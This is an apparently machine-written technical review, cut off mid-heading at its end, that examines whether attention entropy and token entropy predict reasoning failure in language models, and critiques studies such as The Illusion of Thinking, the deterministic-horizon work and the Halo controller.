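# Attention entropy and token entropy as predictors of reasoning failure in language models

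## What reasoning collapse, attention entropy and token entropy are

Researchers can compute attention entropy and token entropy while a language model generates text. Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the text so far. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next words. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether either quantity predicts a reasoning failure, in which a model works through a problem at length and arrives at a wrong answer. A reliable predictor would let a user discard the output, or a program stop and restart the model, without knowing the right answer.

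### Tokens, traces and attention heads

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) write the question x and the tokens produced so far as a state sₜ = (x, a₁, …, aₜ), from which the model computes the distribution for the next token. Each token, including a mistaken one, therefore becomes part of the input for all later tokens.

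Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, and it can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

The model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For the position being processed, each head computes a score for every visible position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of the information at those positions. The weights therefore have the form of a probability distribution, so the formula that measures the spread of next-token probabilities also measures the spread of attention.

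### The entropy formula

That formula is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is the sum of each probability times the negative of its base-2 logarithm. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each, the likely token contributes 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and each unlikely one contributes 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.216, for a total of about 0.57 bits. Four equally likely tokens give 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, and a single token with probability 1 gives zero. Some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, a larger unit, so 0.57 bits becomes 0.39 nats.

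Token entropy is calculated only from the token probabilities, so a model that puts 0.9 on the wrong digit has the same token entropy as one that puts 0.9 on the right digit. A high value may mean only that several phrasings would work equally well. Calculating token entropy exactly requires the whole probability distribution, but commercial interfaces often return log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) for only the top 20 tokens.

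*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to the attention weights that one position gives to all the others, then averages over positions. Researchers usually average over heads and layers as well, and the result depends on whether they average before or after computing the entropy. If one head puts all its weight on one token and a second head puts all its weight on another, each has an entropy of zero, so the average entropy is zero. Averaging the weights first gives an even split between the two tokens, which has an entropy of 1 bit. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) averages the weights first, so its figures are not directly comparable with averages of single-head entropies.

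The maximum possible attention entropy also rises with the length of the text. Over N visible positions it is log₂ N, which is 6.6 bits for 100 positions and 13.3 bits for 10,000. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, acknowledge that some of the growth they measure over a trace comes from this rising maximum. The default score in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* divides the raw entropy by log N. One variant keeps only the k largest weights, another keeps only the first 256 positions, and both rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. However, dividing by log N can itself create a trend. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over eight tokens has a raw entropy of 3 bits at any length, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.45 at 100 positions to 0.23 at 10,000.

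Other measures use final answers instead of tokens. If a model completes the same half-finished trace ten times, and eight completions end in 12 and two in 15, the answer entropy at that point is 0.72 bits. Semantic entropy is calculated the same way after grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "12" and "twelve". Self-consistency samples several whole traces from the question and uses the share that agree on an answer as the confidence in it. All three take several times as much computing as a single trace, whereas token and attention entropy come from a single run.

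### The meanings of "collapse"

In much of this literature, reasoning collapse is a steep fall in accuracy as problems become deeper or longer. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, formally define the collapse threshold as the complexity λ at which the success rate, Acc(λ), falls most steeply. Finding this threshold does not establish that a collapse occurred, since even a gradual decline has a steepest point.

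Kim and colleagues use the same term for a single trace that goes wrong. They ran Qwen models that had no special reasoning training on 600 mathematics problems, eight times each, and used GPT-5 to label the output for incoherence, runaway invention, repetition, topic drift and endless loops. Between 50 and 83 percent of the wrong answers showed at least one of these. In what they call silent divergence, each step follows from the previous one, but the probable answer drifts away from the correct one, and no contradiction appears that might prompt a correction. The labels depend on one model's judgement. The divergence is "silent" only in the narrow sense that no contradiction appears, because anyone reading the text can see a loop.

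A collapsed trace does not recover on its own, but intervention can sometimes help it recover. The same researchers cut failed traces at various points, added a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15 percent of the failed attempts then reached the right answer.

The term also refers to changes during training. In the "template collapse" that *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes, a model's reasoning stays fluent and varied but stops depending on the question.

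"Attention entropy collapse" is a training problem in which attention concentrates on a single token, as Hong and Lee (2025) describe it in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*. Zhai and colleagues coined "entropy collapse" for pathologically low attention entropy, which is the opposite of the diffuse attention in the idea that diffuse attention accompanies reasoning failure. The collapse makes training unstable, which is a separate problem from a trained model failing at a long problem. In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues made an image model's attention ten times sharper partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered, though with lower accuracy.

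The training literature also describes rank collapse, in which too much mixing leaves all tokens with the same internal representation. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) derives both conditions from one theory, with a sharp transition between them that depends on the variance of the initial attention weights.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

The current debate about falling accuracy began in June 2025 with puzzle experiments at Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose puzzles because this let them raise the difficulty gradually without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 and 10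 disks need 1,023. The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World.

The researchers drew 25 samples per model at each size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens for the models whose traces they could read. Accuracy declined with difficulty, then dropped to near zero beyond a threshold that differed between models. The reasoning grew longer up to about the same threshold and then got shorter, leaving most of the token budget unused. Giving the model the solution algorithm in the prompt did not noticeably move the threshold.

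Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that much of this came from the experimental design. Some outputs broke off with a remark that the pattern continued and the full list would be too long. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, but the grading program marked every attempt as a failure. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one. The first objection, about output limits, is weaker than the other two. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before 9. Lawsen answers that models stop before they reach the real limit, but there were few trials.

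In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles above five pairs. They pointed out that the first wrong move in an 8-disk Hanoi puzzle came around move 40 of 255, long before any length limit, and that River Crossing accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

Later tests showed that output length explains only part of the Hanoi result and that unsolvable instances had badly distorted the River Crossing result. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the burden of a long output. It still began to fail at about 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or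 five pairs and a boat for three, where few valid sequences exist. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, found that letting a model make one Hanoi move at a time through a software tool and see the resulting position did not delay the collapse.

Compounding errors account for much of the failure. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, it succeeds 73 percent of the time on the 31 moves of a 5-disk puzzle, 28 percent on the 127 moves of a 7-disk puzzle and 8 percent on the 255 moves of an 8-disk puzzle. Accuracy therefore falls sharply as disks are added, even though the model is no worse at any single move. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation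 to estimate the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s as about ln s / ln p. For a 50 percent success rate, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9 percent.

To test execution separately from planning, the same team gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on, so the constant p is a simplification. It declined further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps in one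 go, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. *LEAD* (2026) also attributes many failures on long tasks to execution.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move of a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle to a separate model call with only the information needed for that move, and sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. The system made more than a million moves without an error, using fairly small models that do no extended reasoning. This is consistent with the results of Su and colleagues, whose model also moved one disk at a time but had no vote to catch its mistakes. It shows that the models could do each step and that the difficulty was in chaining the steps together. But compounding errors do not fully explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make over 100 correct moves with 10 disks and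 fewer than 50 with 12, a drop that a fixed error rate per move would not predict.

The most recent of these tests, by Utsho and colleagues, gave nine puzzles to six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Average success fell most sharply between the third and fourth difficulty levels, but the threshold varied widely. GPT-5 Pro solved logic (Boolean satisfiability) problems up to level 6, while most others failed from level 3, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Rubik's Cube at level 6. Nearly every model failed Sudoku from the start. Part of Lawsen's complaint applies to the scoring, because the "collapse" category consists of answers that were incomplete or that the checking program could not parse. The fall in accuracy looks real, but the difficulty at which it occurs depends on the model, puzzle and answer format, and has shifted with better models.

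If errors accumulate with the number of steps, any entropy measure that also grows with the number of steps will correlate with failure, whether or not it carries information about the individual trace.

### How to score a predictor

Suppose a model writes five traces with average token entropies of 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 bits, and the traces at 1.2 and 0.7 end in wrong answers.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. With wrong answers coded as 1 and right answers as 0, the correlation between entropy and error here is 0.62. A correlation can come entirely from a third quantity that affects both. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that puzzle depth could entirely explain the link they report between attention entropy and accuracy on permutation puzzles, since both change with depth. Length control tests whether trace length has a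 similar effect, by checking whether the score still predicts errors among traces of similar length.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The five traces make six wrong–right pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

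PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how many alarms are false. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong traces that the score flags. In the list ranked from highest entropy to lowest, precision is 1 at the first wrong answer and two thirds at the second. The average of the two, a common estimate of the area, is again 0.83, but guessing would score the failure rate, here 0.4. Unlike AUROC, PR-AUC falls as failures become rarer, even if the score separates right from wrong answers equally well. For example, an alarm might catch 80 percent of wrong answers and go off on 10 percent of right ones. Among 1,000 traces, 89 percent of its alarms are correct if there are 500 failures, but only 30 percent are correct if there are 50.

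Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a system gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence in each, and 80 are right, it is well calibrated on those answers.

A confidence score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a system gives 99 percent confidence to 50 right answers and 95 percent to 50 wrong ones. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the average confidence is 97 percent while the accuracy is 50 percent, and a user who trusted the scores would accept all 50 errors. To turn entropy, which is measured in bits, into a probability that an answer is right, a researcher has to fit a conversion on traces whose answers are known. A conversion fitted on easy problems can be far off on hard ones, even if entropy still ranks the answers well.

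### Prediction and recognition

The average entropy of a trace can be computed only once the trace is complete. It can help someone decide whether to accept the answer, but it comes too late to stop a failure in progress. An early warning has to use only the part already written, such as the first fifth, and its AUROC has to be calculated from that part alone. Entropy at the midpoint of a trace or over its last tenth breaks this rule in a way that is easy to miss, because finding either position requires knowing where the trace will end.

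A warning that comes before the final answer may still come after the mistake. In the 8-disk Hanoi puzzles of Shojaee and colleagues, an alarm at move 100 would have come 155 moves before the wrong final answer but about 60 moves after the first wrong move. They also found that in failed attempts models often fixed on an early wrong solution and spent the remaining tokens on it, which leaves little time for a warning. Delay also makes recovery less likely. When Kim and colleagues restarted failed traces from later points, fewer recovered, with or without the added doubt. Without the added doubt, almost none recovered once nine tenths of the trace was in place.

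## Attention entropy as a warning that accuracy will fall

One proposal is that as a reasoning trace grows, attention spreads over more text and gives less weight to the earlier result that the next step depends on. The model would then make more mistakes per step, and the mistakes would accumulate. If this is right, attention entropy should rise before accuracy falls, so it could serve as a warning. Guo and colleagues looked for this pattern in puzzles of increasing depth. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, built a controller that restarts a model when its attention has spread too far. Below, "reasoning collapse" means a steep fall in accuracy with depth, except when describing the work of Li, Wu and colleagues, where it means the step at which a single trace goes wrong.

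### Why attention should spread

Suppose a model sorts a list by swapping neighbours and writes out the whole list after every swap. To write the list that follows swap 20, it has to read the list that followed swap 19, and by then the trace contains many similar lists. An attention head that does this well gives the right tokens a higher score than the others. For a single right token with score s, softmax gives a weight of

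a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where the sⱼ are the scores of all the other tokens. Every new token adds a positive term to the denominator, so a falls unless the right token's lead grows. If it leads every other token by 5, it gets 60 percent of the weight in a text of 100 tokens and 1.5 percent in a text of 10,000. If it leads by 10, it gets 99.6 percent and 69 percent.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this spreading is unavoidable in long enough text if scores stay within fixed limits. *LM-Infinite* (2023) gives a lower bound on the entropy over n tokens, which is at least ln n − 2B nats if every score lies between −B and B. This bound is too weak to matter at the length of many reasoning traces. With B = 5, the right token's score can lead every other score by 10, and the bound is negative, so it rules nothing out, until the text passes 22,000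 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B's traces on the main puzzles of Guo and colleagues averaged 1,423 tokens, and at that length a lead of 10 still puts 94 percent of the attention weight on the right token. A model can also compensate as the text grows, because the lead it needs rises only with the logarithm of the length, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows.

Some developers compensate by multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length, which widens the gaps between them. In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) list Qwen and SSMax among the methods that do this, while YaRN uses the squared logarithm. They prove that a logarithmic factor is the right order of magnitude in a simplified attention layer. Attention becomes almost uniform if the factor is too small, and each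 token attends only to itself if it is too large. Another remedy is to apply softmax only to the k tokens with the highest scores, so that entropy cannot exceed log k however long the text is (*DashAttention*, 2026).

Measurements also show less spreading than the theory might suggest. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) found that most heads in a model without position encoding had the same entropy at every position. Guo and colleagues found that the number of positions needed to cover 95 percent of the attention in Llama-3.3-70B rose from about 32 in a context of 2,000 tokens to about 140 in one of 32,000. As a share of the context, this was a fall from 1.6 percent to 0.4 percent.

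### Accuracy and entropy in permutation puzzles

PermutationProbe, the main task of Guo and colleagues, asks a model to find a sequence of swaps between neighbouring items that turns one list into another. A puzzle's depth is the fewest swaps that solve it, and the 5,000 puzzles had depths from 1 to 60. GPT-4o solved 87.5 percent of puzzles at depths up to 10, 43 percent at depths 21 to 30, and 6.6 percent at depths above 50.

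The researchers call the depth at which accuracy falls below 50 percent the deterministic horizon. Across twelve models, it ranged from 19 steps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. The horizon is a coarse summary of a model's ability. GPT-4o had a shorter horizon than Llama-3.3-70B (22 steps against 28), yet it solved 28 percent of the puzzles deeper than 20 steps, while Llama-3.3-70B solved 25 percent. Horizons were in a similar range on seven other tasks, including simulated automata, Python variable tracking and database queries.

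To describe the decline, Guo and colleagues let the error rate per step grow with depth d:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

ε₀ is the starting error rate, and γ/L is its increase per step. For GPT-4o, the fitted values are 0.02 and 0.001, so the error rate rises from about 2 percent at the start to 5 percent by step 30. The chance of completing d steps without an error is then at most about exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²). This bound falls to 50 percent at 22 steps and to 35 percent at 30 steps, where the team observed 34 percent accuracy. With a constant error rate of 2 percent, it would fall to 50 percent at 35 steps.

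A growing error rate fits GPT-4o's results better than a constant one, explaining 89 percent of the variance instead of 71. Adding a squared term improves the fit further, but the team kept the simpler formula because its parameters are easier to interpret. The fit uses only depth and accuracy, not attention, and the error rate could also grow because deeper puzzles use longer lists, which are harder to copy correctly. The lists have to get longer because a list of 8 elements never needs more than 28 swaps. The automaton task partly addresses this problem by varying the number of steps separately from the number of possible states, and GPT-4o's horizon there was 21.

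The researchers also tested whether training could remove the limit. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest solutions, its accuracy beyond depth 20 rose by only 0.9 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the limit is in the architecture. But they trained only one small model on a modest dataset, and the result would look the same if the errors had nothing to do with attention.

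To measure attention entropy, the team recorded 500 traces from each of five open-weight models. They computed the entropy of every head at every token position, averaged it over heads, and correlated the average with accuracy per step. They measured entropy in bits and did not divide it by its maximum.

| Model | Mean entropy (bits) | Correlation with accuracy | Growth (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
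| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.21 | −0.74 | 0.023 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4.18 | −0.73 | 0.024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.87 | −0.71 | 0.028 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.03 | −0.69 | 0.029 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.92 | −0.68 | 0.031 |

In Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation strengthened from −0.42 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.68 in the middle half and −0.74 in the last quarter. On the automaton and Python tasks, the correlations for the three models the team measured were between −0.69 and −0.73.

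The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The accuracy tests included o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, but outside researchers cannot read the attention weights of closed models. DeepSeek-R1 has public weights, but the team ran it through a commercial interface and recorded no attention. Later work on attention and long inputs, discussed below, also used small models of the same generation, so it is unclear whether the correlation holds in current reasoning models. The horizon has probably lengthened. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, although a running total is much easier to track than a list of 16 elements.

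### How depth alone could produce the correlation

Entropy rises and accuracy falls as depth increases, so the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, if depth has a correlation of 0.9 with entropy and −0.8 with accuracy, and nothing else links the two, the correlation between entropy and accuracy will be 0.9 × −0.8 = −0.72. That is in the middle of the range that Guo and colleagues report.

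Partial correlation removes the part that depth explains. With r for the ordinary correlations, H for entropy, A for accuracy and D for depth, it is

(r(H,A) − r(H,D) × r(A,D)) / √((1 − r(H,D)²)(1 − r(A,D)²))

With the numbers above, an observed correlation of −0.72 gives a partial correlation of zero, −0.74 gives −0.08, and −0.80 gives −0.31. We can therefore infer little about the direct link from the observed correlation alone. Calculating the partial correlation also requires the correlations of entropy with depth and of accuracy with depth, which Guo and colleagues do not report.

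Shared depth could explain why entropy and accuracy correlate more strongly in later layers, though the team suggests this pattern is indirect evidence of something more. Entropy in late layers may track position in the trace more closely. If accuracy correlates −0.8 with depth, and entropy correlates 0.53 with depth in early layers and 0.93 in late layers, shared depth alone would produce correlations between entropy and accuracy of −0.42 and −0.74, the two values the team found.

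The correlations are also probably between averages. After a correct step, the next step contained an error only 3.1 percent of the time. With errors this rare, entropy would have to separate right and wrong steps almost perfectly to produce a correlation of −0.7 across individual steps. Averaging accuracy over many traces at each depth removes most of the variation between traces and leaves mainly the trend with depth. The correlation may therefore be of very little use for judging whether a particular trace is going wrong.

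### How much of the error growth entropy could explain

Guo and colleagues also estimate that rising attention entropy could account for only about 11 percent of the growth in GPT-4o's error rate. The error rate starts at 0.02 and grows by 0.001 per step, which is 5 percent of its starting value. Entropy grows by 0.023 bits per step from a typical level of 4.2 bits, or 0.55 percent. They assume that error is proportional to entropy, so entropy's share of the growth is 0.55/5. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention on the tokens that hold the current state, but they did not measure that loss.

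This estimate combines an error rate from GPT-4o with entropy from open-weight models, but the figures for Llama-3.1-8B allow a comparison within one model. Its error rate starts at 0.027 and grows by 0.0012 per step, or 4.4 percent of the starting value. Its entropy grows by 0.028 bits from an average of 3.87, or 0.72 percent. Entropy's share, the ratio of these two percentages, is about 16 percent, which is still small.

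Entropy therefore shortens the horizon only slightly. With a constant error rate of 2 percent per step, accuracy would fall to 50 percent at 35 steps. Including only the 11 percent of the growth in error rate that comes from entropy lowers this to 32 steps, while including all of the growth lowers it to 22. Entropy could still be a useful warning if it rises together with whatever causes the rest of the growth, but the mechanism does not guarantee that it does.

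### Entropy that rises without a loss of focus

Attention entropy can rise partly because its maximum, log₂ t, grows with the number of visible positions t. Guo and colleagues argue that the growth they measured exceeds the growth of this maximum after step 50. The slope of log₂ t is 1.44/t, which falls below Llama-3.3-70B's measured growth of 0.023 bits per step only after about step 63. Entropy grows faster in Mistral-7B, so the crossing comes at about step 47. Step 50 is therefore roughly right for the smaller models but too early for the two largest.

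The maximum depends on the number of tokens, while the measured growth is per reasoning step, but converting tokens to steps changes the result only a little. If the prompt is as long as ten reasoning steps, the crossing for Llama-3.3-70B moves from step 63 to about step 53. A more serious problem is that both crossings come well after the horizon, and the deepest puzzles have a depth of only 60. At step 22, where GPT-4o's accuracy falls to half, the maximum is still rising by 0.066 bits per step, almost three times the measured growth. Entropy as a fraction of its maximum could therefore be falling over the range where most of the accuracy is lost.

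This does not make the measured growth an artefact. The maximum is an upper limit, and a head that always attends to the same few tokens shows no growth at all. But entropy can also rise when a head's focus has not changed. Suppose a head keeps 0.9 of its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, give an exact formula for such cases:

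H = H_b(w) + (1 − w) × H_rest

The entropy of a head's attention is H_b(w) + (1 − w) × H_rest, where w is the weight on the chosen token, H_b(w) is the entropy of the two-way split between that token and everything else, and H_rest is the entropy of the remaining weight after rescaling it to sum to 1. With w = 0.9, the first term is 0.47 bits. If the remaining weight is spread evenly over 100 other positions, the second term is 0.1 × 6.64 = 0.66 bits, and the total is 1.13 bits. Over 10,000 positions, the second term is 0.1 × 13.29 = 1.33 bits, and the total is 1.80 bits. Entropy is 59 percent higher in the second case, although the weight on the chosen token is the same.

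Real heads often look like this, but the favoured token is usually the first one in the text, whatever it contains. This token, called an attention sink, receives about 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama-3.1-405B. A small change in the sink's share has a large effect on entropy. If the remaining attention is spread evenly over 1,000 other positions, lowering the sink's share from 0.9 to 0.8 raises entropy from 1.47 to 2.71 bits, a larger increase than Llama-3.3-70B's average entropy showed over 50 reasoning steps. Papamichalis and Ruane recommend reporting the sink's share and the entropy of the rest separately. Guo and colleagues report only the total, so the growth they found could come from a weaker sink, wider attention to the reasoning itself, or longer text. Their average also combines very different heads, since *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) finds some with almost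 no entropy throughout and others whose entropy changes from token to token.

### The Halo controller

Li and colleagues use attention entropy to decide when to interrupt a model. Their theory treats a trace as a path that random noise pushes away from the correct one. Each step multiplies the existing deviation by e^λ and adds new noise with variance σ². If the model can tolerate a total variance of Ψ, the longest reliable trace has

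N ≈ (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

steps. With λ = 0.1 and Ψ at 100 times σ², the limit is about 16 steps. Doubling the tolerance raises it only to 19, while doubling λ lowers it to 10.

Measuring λ directly would be too expensive, so the team assumes that it rises in a straight line with attention entropy. For Llama-3-70B, their formula for this drift rate is

λ = −2.5 + 0.85H

where H is the entropy averaged over all heads and layers. The drift is positive when H exceeds 2.5/0.85 = 2.94. Their controller, Halo, keeps a running total of the drift. When the total reaches a threshold, about 5 in their experiments, Halo stops the model and asks it to summarise what it has established so far. It then deletes the reasoning and starts again from the question and the summary.

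The assumption that diffuse attention amplifies errors is open to doubt. Li and colleagues note that averaging over many positions normally reduces independent noise, but they argue that repeated reasoning steps reverse this effect. In the model that Chen and colleagues analyse, nearly uniform attention makes the internal representations of different tokens more similar, as in rank collapse. This could also cause mistakes, because different states would be harder to distinguish. But this process differs from a deviation that grows at each step, and the formula for N would not describe it.

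### Problems with the calibration and the 0.88 correlation

To obtain the two coefficients, Li and colleagues ran the model on 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and marked by hand the first step where the logic went wrong. They labelled that step and every later one unstable and every earlier one stable, then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the label from entropy. The unstable steps in a trace are therefore always the last ones, so any quantity that rises with the length of the text, such as the number of steps, would separate the labels well. The threshold of 2.94 may mark the entropy typical of late steps rather than the entropy at which reasoning becomes unstable.

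The team's main evidence that entropy tracks instability is a correlation of 0.88 between the running total and what they call semantic drift, averaged over more than 500 runs. Both quantities accumulate over the steps, so both can grow with length even if they are unrelated. For example, two totals whose steps vary independently, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, will typically correlate at about 0.93 over 28 steps, the average solution length the researchers give for Omni-MATH. A convincing test would compare the step-by-step changes in the two quantities, or compare different traces at the same step.

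It is also unclear how Li and colleagues measured the drift. They define it as the distance between the model's hidden state (its internal vector of numbers at a given step) and the corresponding hidden state of GPT-4o, but OpenAI does not make GPT-4o's hidden states public. Even with access, they would need a way to translate between the two models, because each has its own internal coordinates and usually a different number of them. They describe no such translation, so the 0.88 is difficult to interpret and other researchers cannot reproduce it.

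They also report that entropy rises sharply 2 to 4 tokens before the collapse, but the annotators marked the collapse by reasoning step, which usually contains many tokens. The warning may also be too short for the controller to act on. For the total to go from zero to 5 within 4 tokens, the drift must average 1.25 per token, which requires an entropy of 4.4. The alerts in their case studies occur at entropies between 2.9 and 3.8. At 2.9, the formula gives a slightly negative drift, so the total would be falling when Halo raised the alert.

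The paper's worked example does not follow from the formula either. Entropy jumps from a baseline of 0.8 to 3.2 at step 15, the drift becomes +0.45, and the total reaches 5.2. But the formula gives a drift of 0.22 at that entropy. If the previous 14 steps were at the baseline, the total would be about −25, and Halo would not intervene.

Li and colleagues also state that reasoning goes wrong more than 85 percent of the time once the total passes the threshold. How useful this is as a warning depends on how often the model fails overall. In their main results, Llama-3-70B without Halo fails on 87.5 percent of the Omni-MATH problems, so a warning given at random would be right about as often.

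### What the controller's results show

Halo raised accuracy on Omni-MATH from 12.5 percent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 42.7 percent. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, accuracy rose from 18.2 to 76.4 percent. Halo used 1.29 times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning.

Much of this gain may not depend on the entropy signal. CoT-Valve, a rival method that keeps traces short without using attention as a signal, reached 40.2 percent on Omni-MATH and 65.8 percent on RULER, with 0.85 times the tokens of ordinary reasoning. Halo scored 2.5 percentage points higher on Omni-MATH. When Halo intervenes, it removes old text, prompts the model to check its progress and restarts its reasoning, and any of these steps might help regardless of when it happened. The published comparisons do not include a version of Halo that restarts at fixed intervals, or at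 random moments with the same frequency, which would show how much the entropy signal contributes.

The figures also conflict. A second table gives Llama-3.1-70B 76.8 percent on Omni-MATH without Halo and 83.4 percent with it. The model's name differs slightly from table to table, but the list of tested models contains only the 3.1 version. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, two tables report different Halo scores, 56.8 and 49.7 percent, for the same settings on the same benchmark. The strongest reported baseline for this model, an adaptive prompting method called AdaCoT, scored 49.3 percent, so Halo's advantage is either 7.5 points or 0.4 points. Until someone resolves these differences, the results are weak evidence that entropy can guide an intervention.

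### Attention to the relevant text

Attention entropy is at best an indirect measure of whether a model is attending to the right thing. An attention head can move all its weight from the correct state to an outdated one without changing its entropy. A direct test would measure the weight on the relevant text and compare inputs of equal length.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, did this for a retrieval task. Each input contained a statement that assigned a four-digit code to a word such as "river", and the model had to recall the code at the end. Liu filled the rest of the input with neutral text or with similar statements that assigned other codes, sometimes to the same word. Liu tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

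Length made little difference with neutral text, and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96 and 100 percent accurate up to 32,000 tokens. With similar statements in the same positions, its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. The drop came mainly from statements that gave the same word a different code. The model's loss measures how much less probable the right answer became. Across 126,473 trials, attention on the correct statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 percent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention on the correct statement fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

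Liu's result supports the part of the proposed mechanism in which models fail because the relevant text loses attention. It also suggests that conflicting statements draw that attention away, and that length matters mainly because longer inputs contain more of them. A trace on a permutation puzzle contains many conflicting statements, since every step writes another version of the same list. The number of earlier versions may therefore matter more than the number of tokens, and total entropy would reflect that number only roughly. However, Liu's task involves no reasoning. Attention and loss also come from the same pass through the model, so the attention measurement gives no advance warning. In inputs without a conflicting statement, it explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation.

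Other evidence suggests that models can fail on long inputs even when their attention cannot spread to irrelevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the information needed to solve a problem and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percent. The researchers then masked the irrelevant tokens, which forces their attention weight to zero. The model could attend only to the text in the short version, spaced farther apart, and accuracy still dropped by a similar amount.

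Masking may itself lower accuracy, so this result does not show that the failure can occur without attention spreading. In Liu's retrieval task, masking the neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. The reason may be that masking creates long gaps between positions that do not occur in training. For multiple-choice questions, the issue is still open, because Liu tested visible neutral text only up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, visible text lowered accuracy from 59.1 to 57.5 percent, and masking lowered it to 53.9 percent.

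### How to separate entropy from depth

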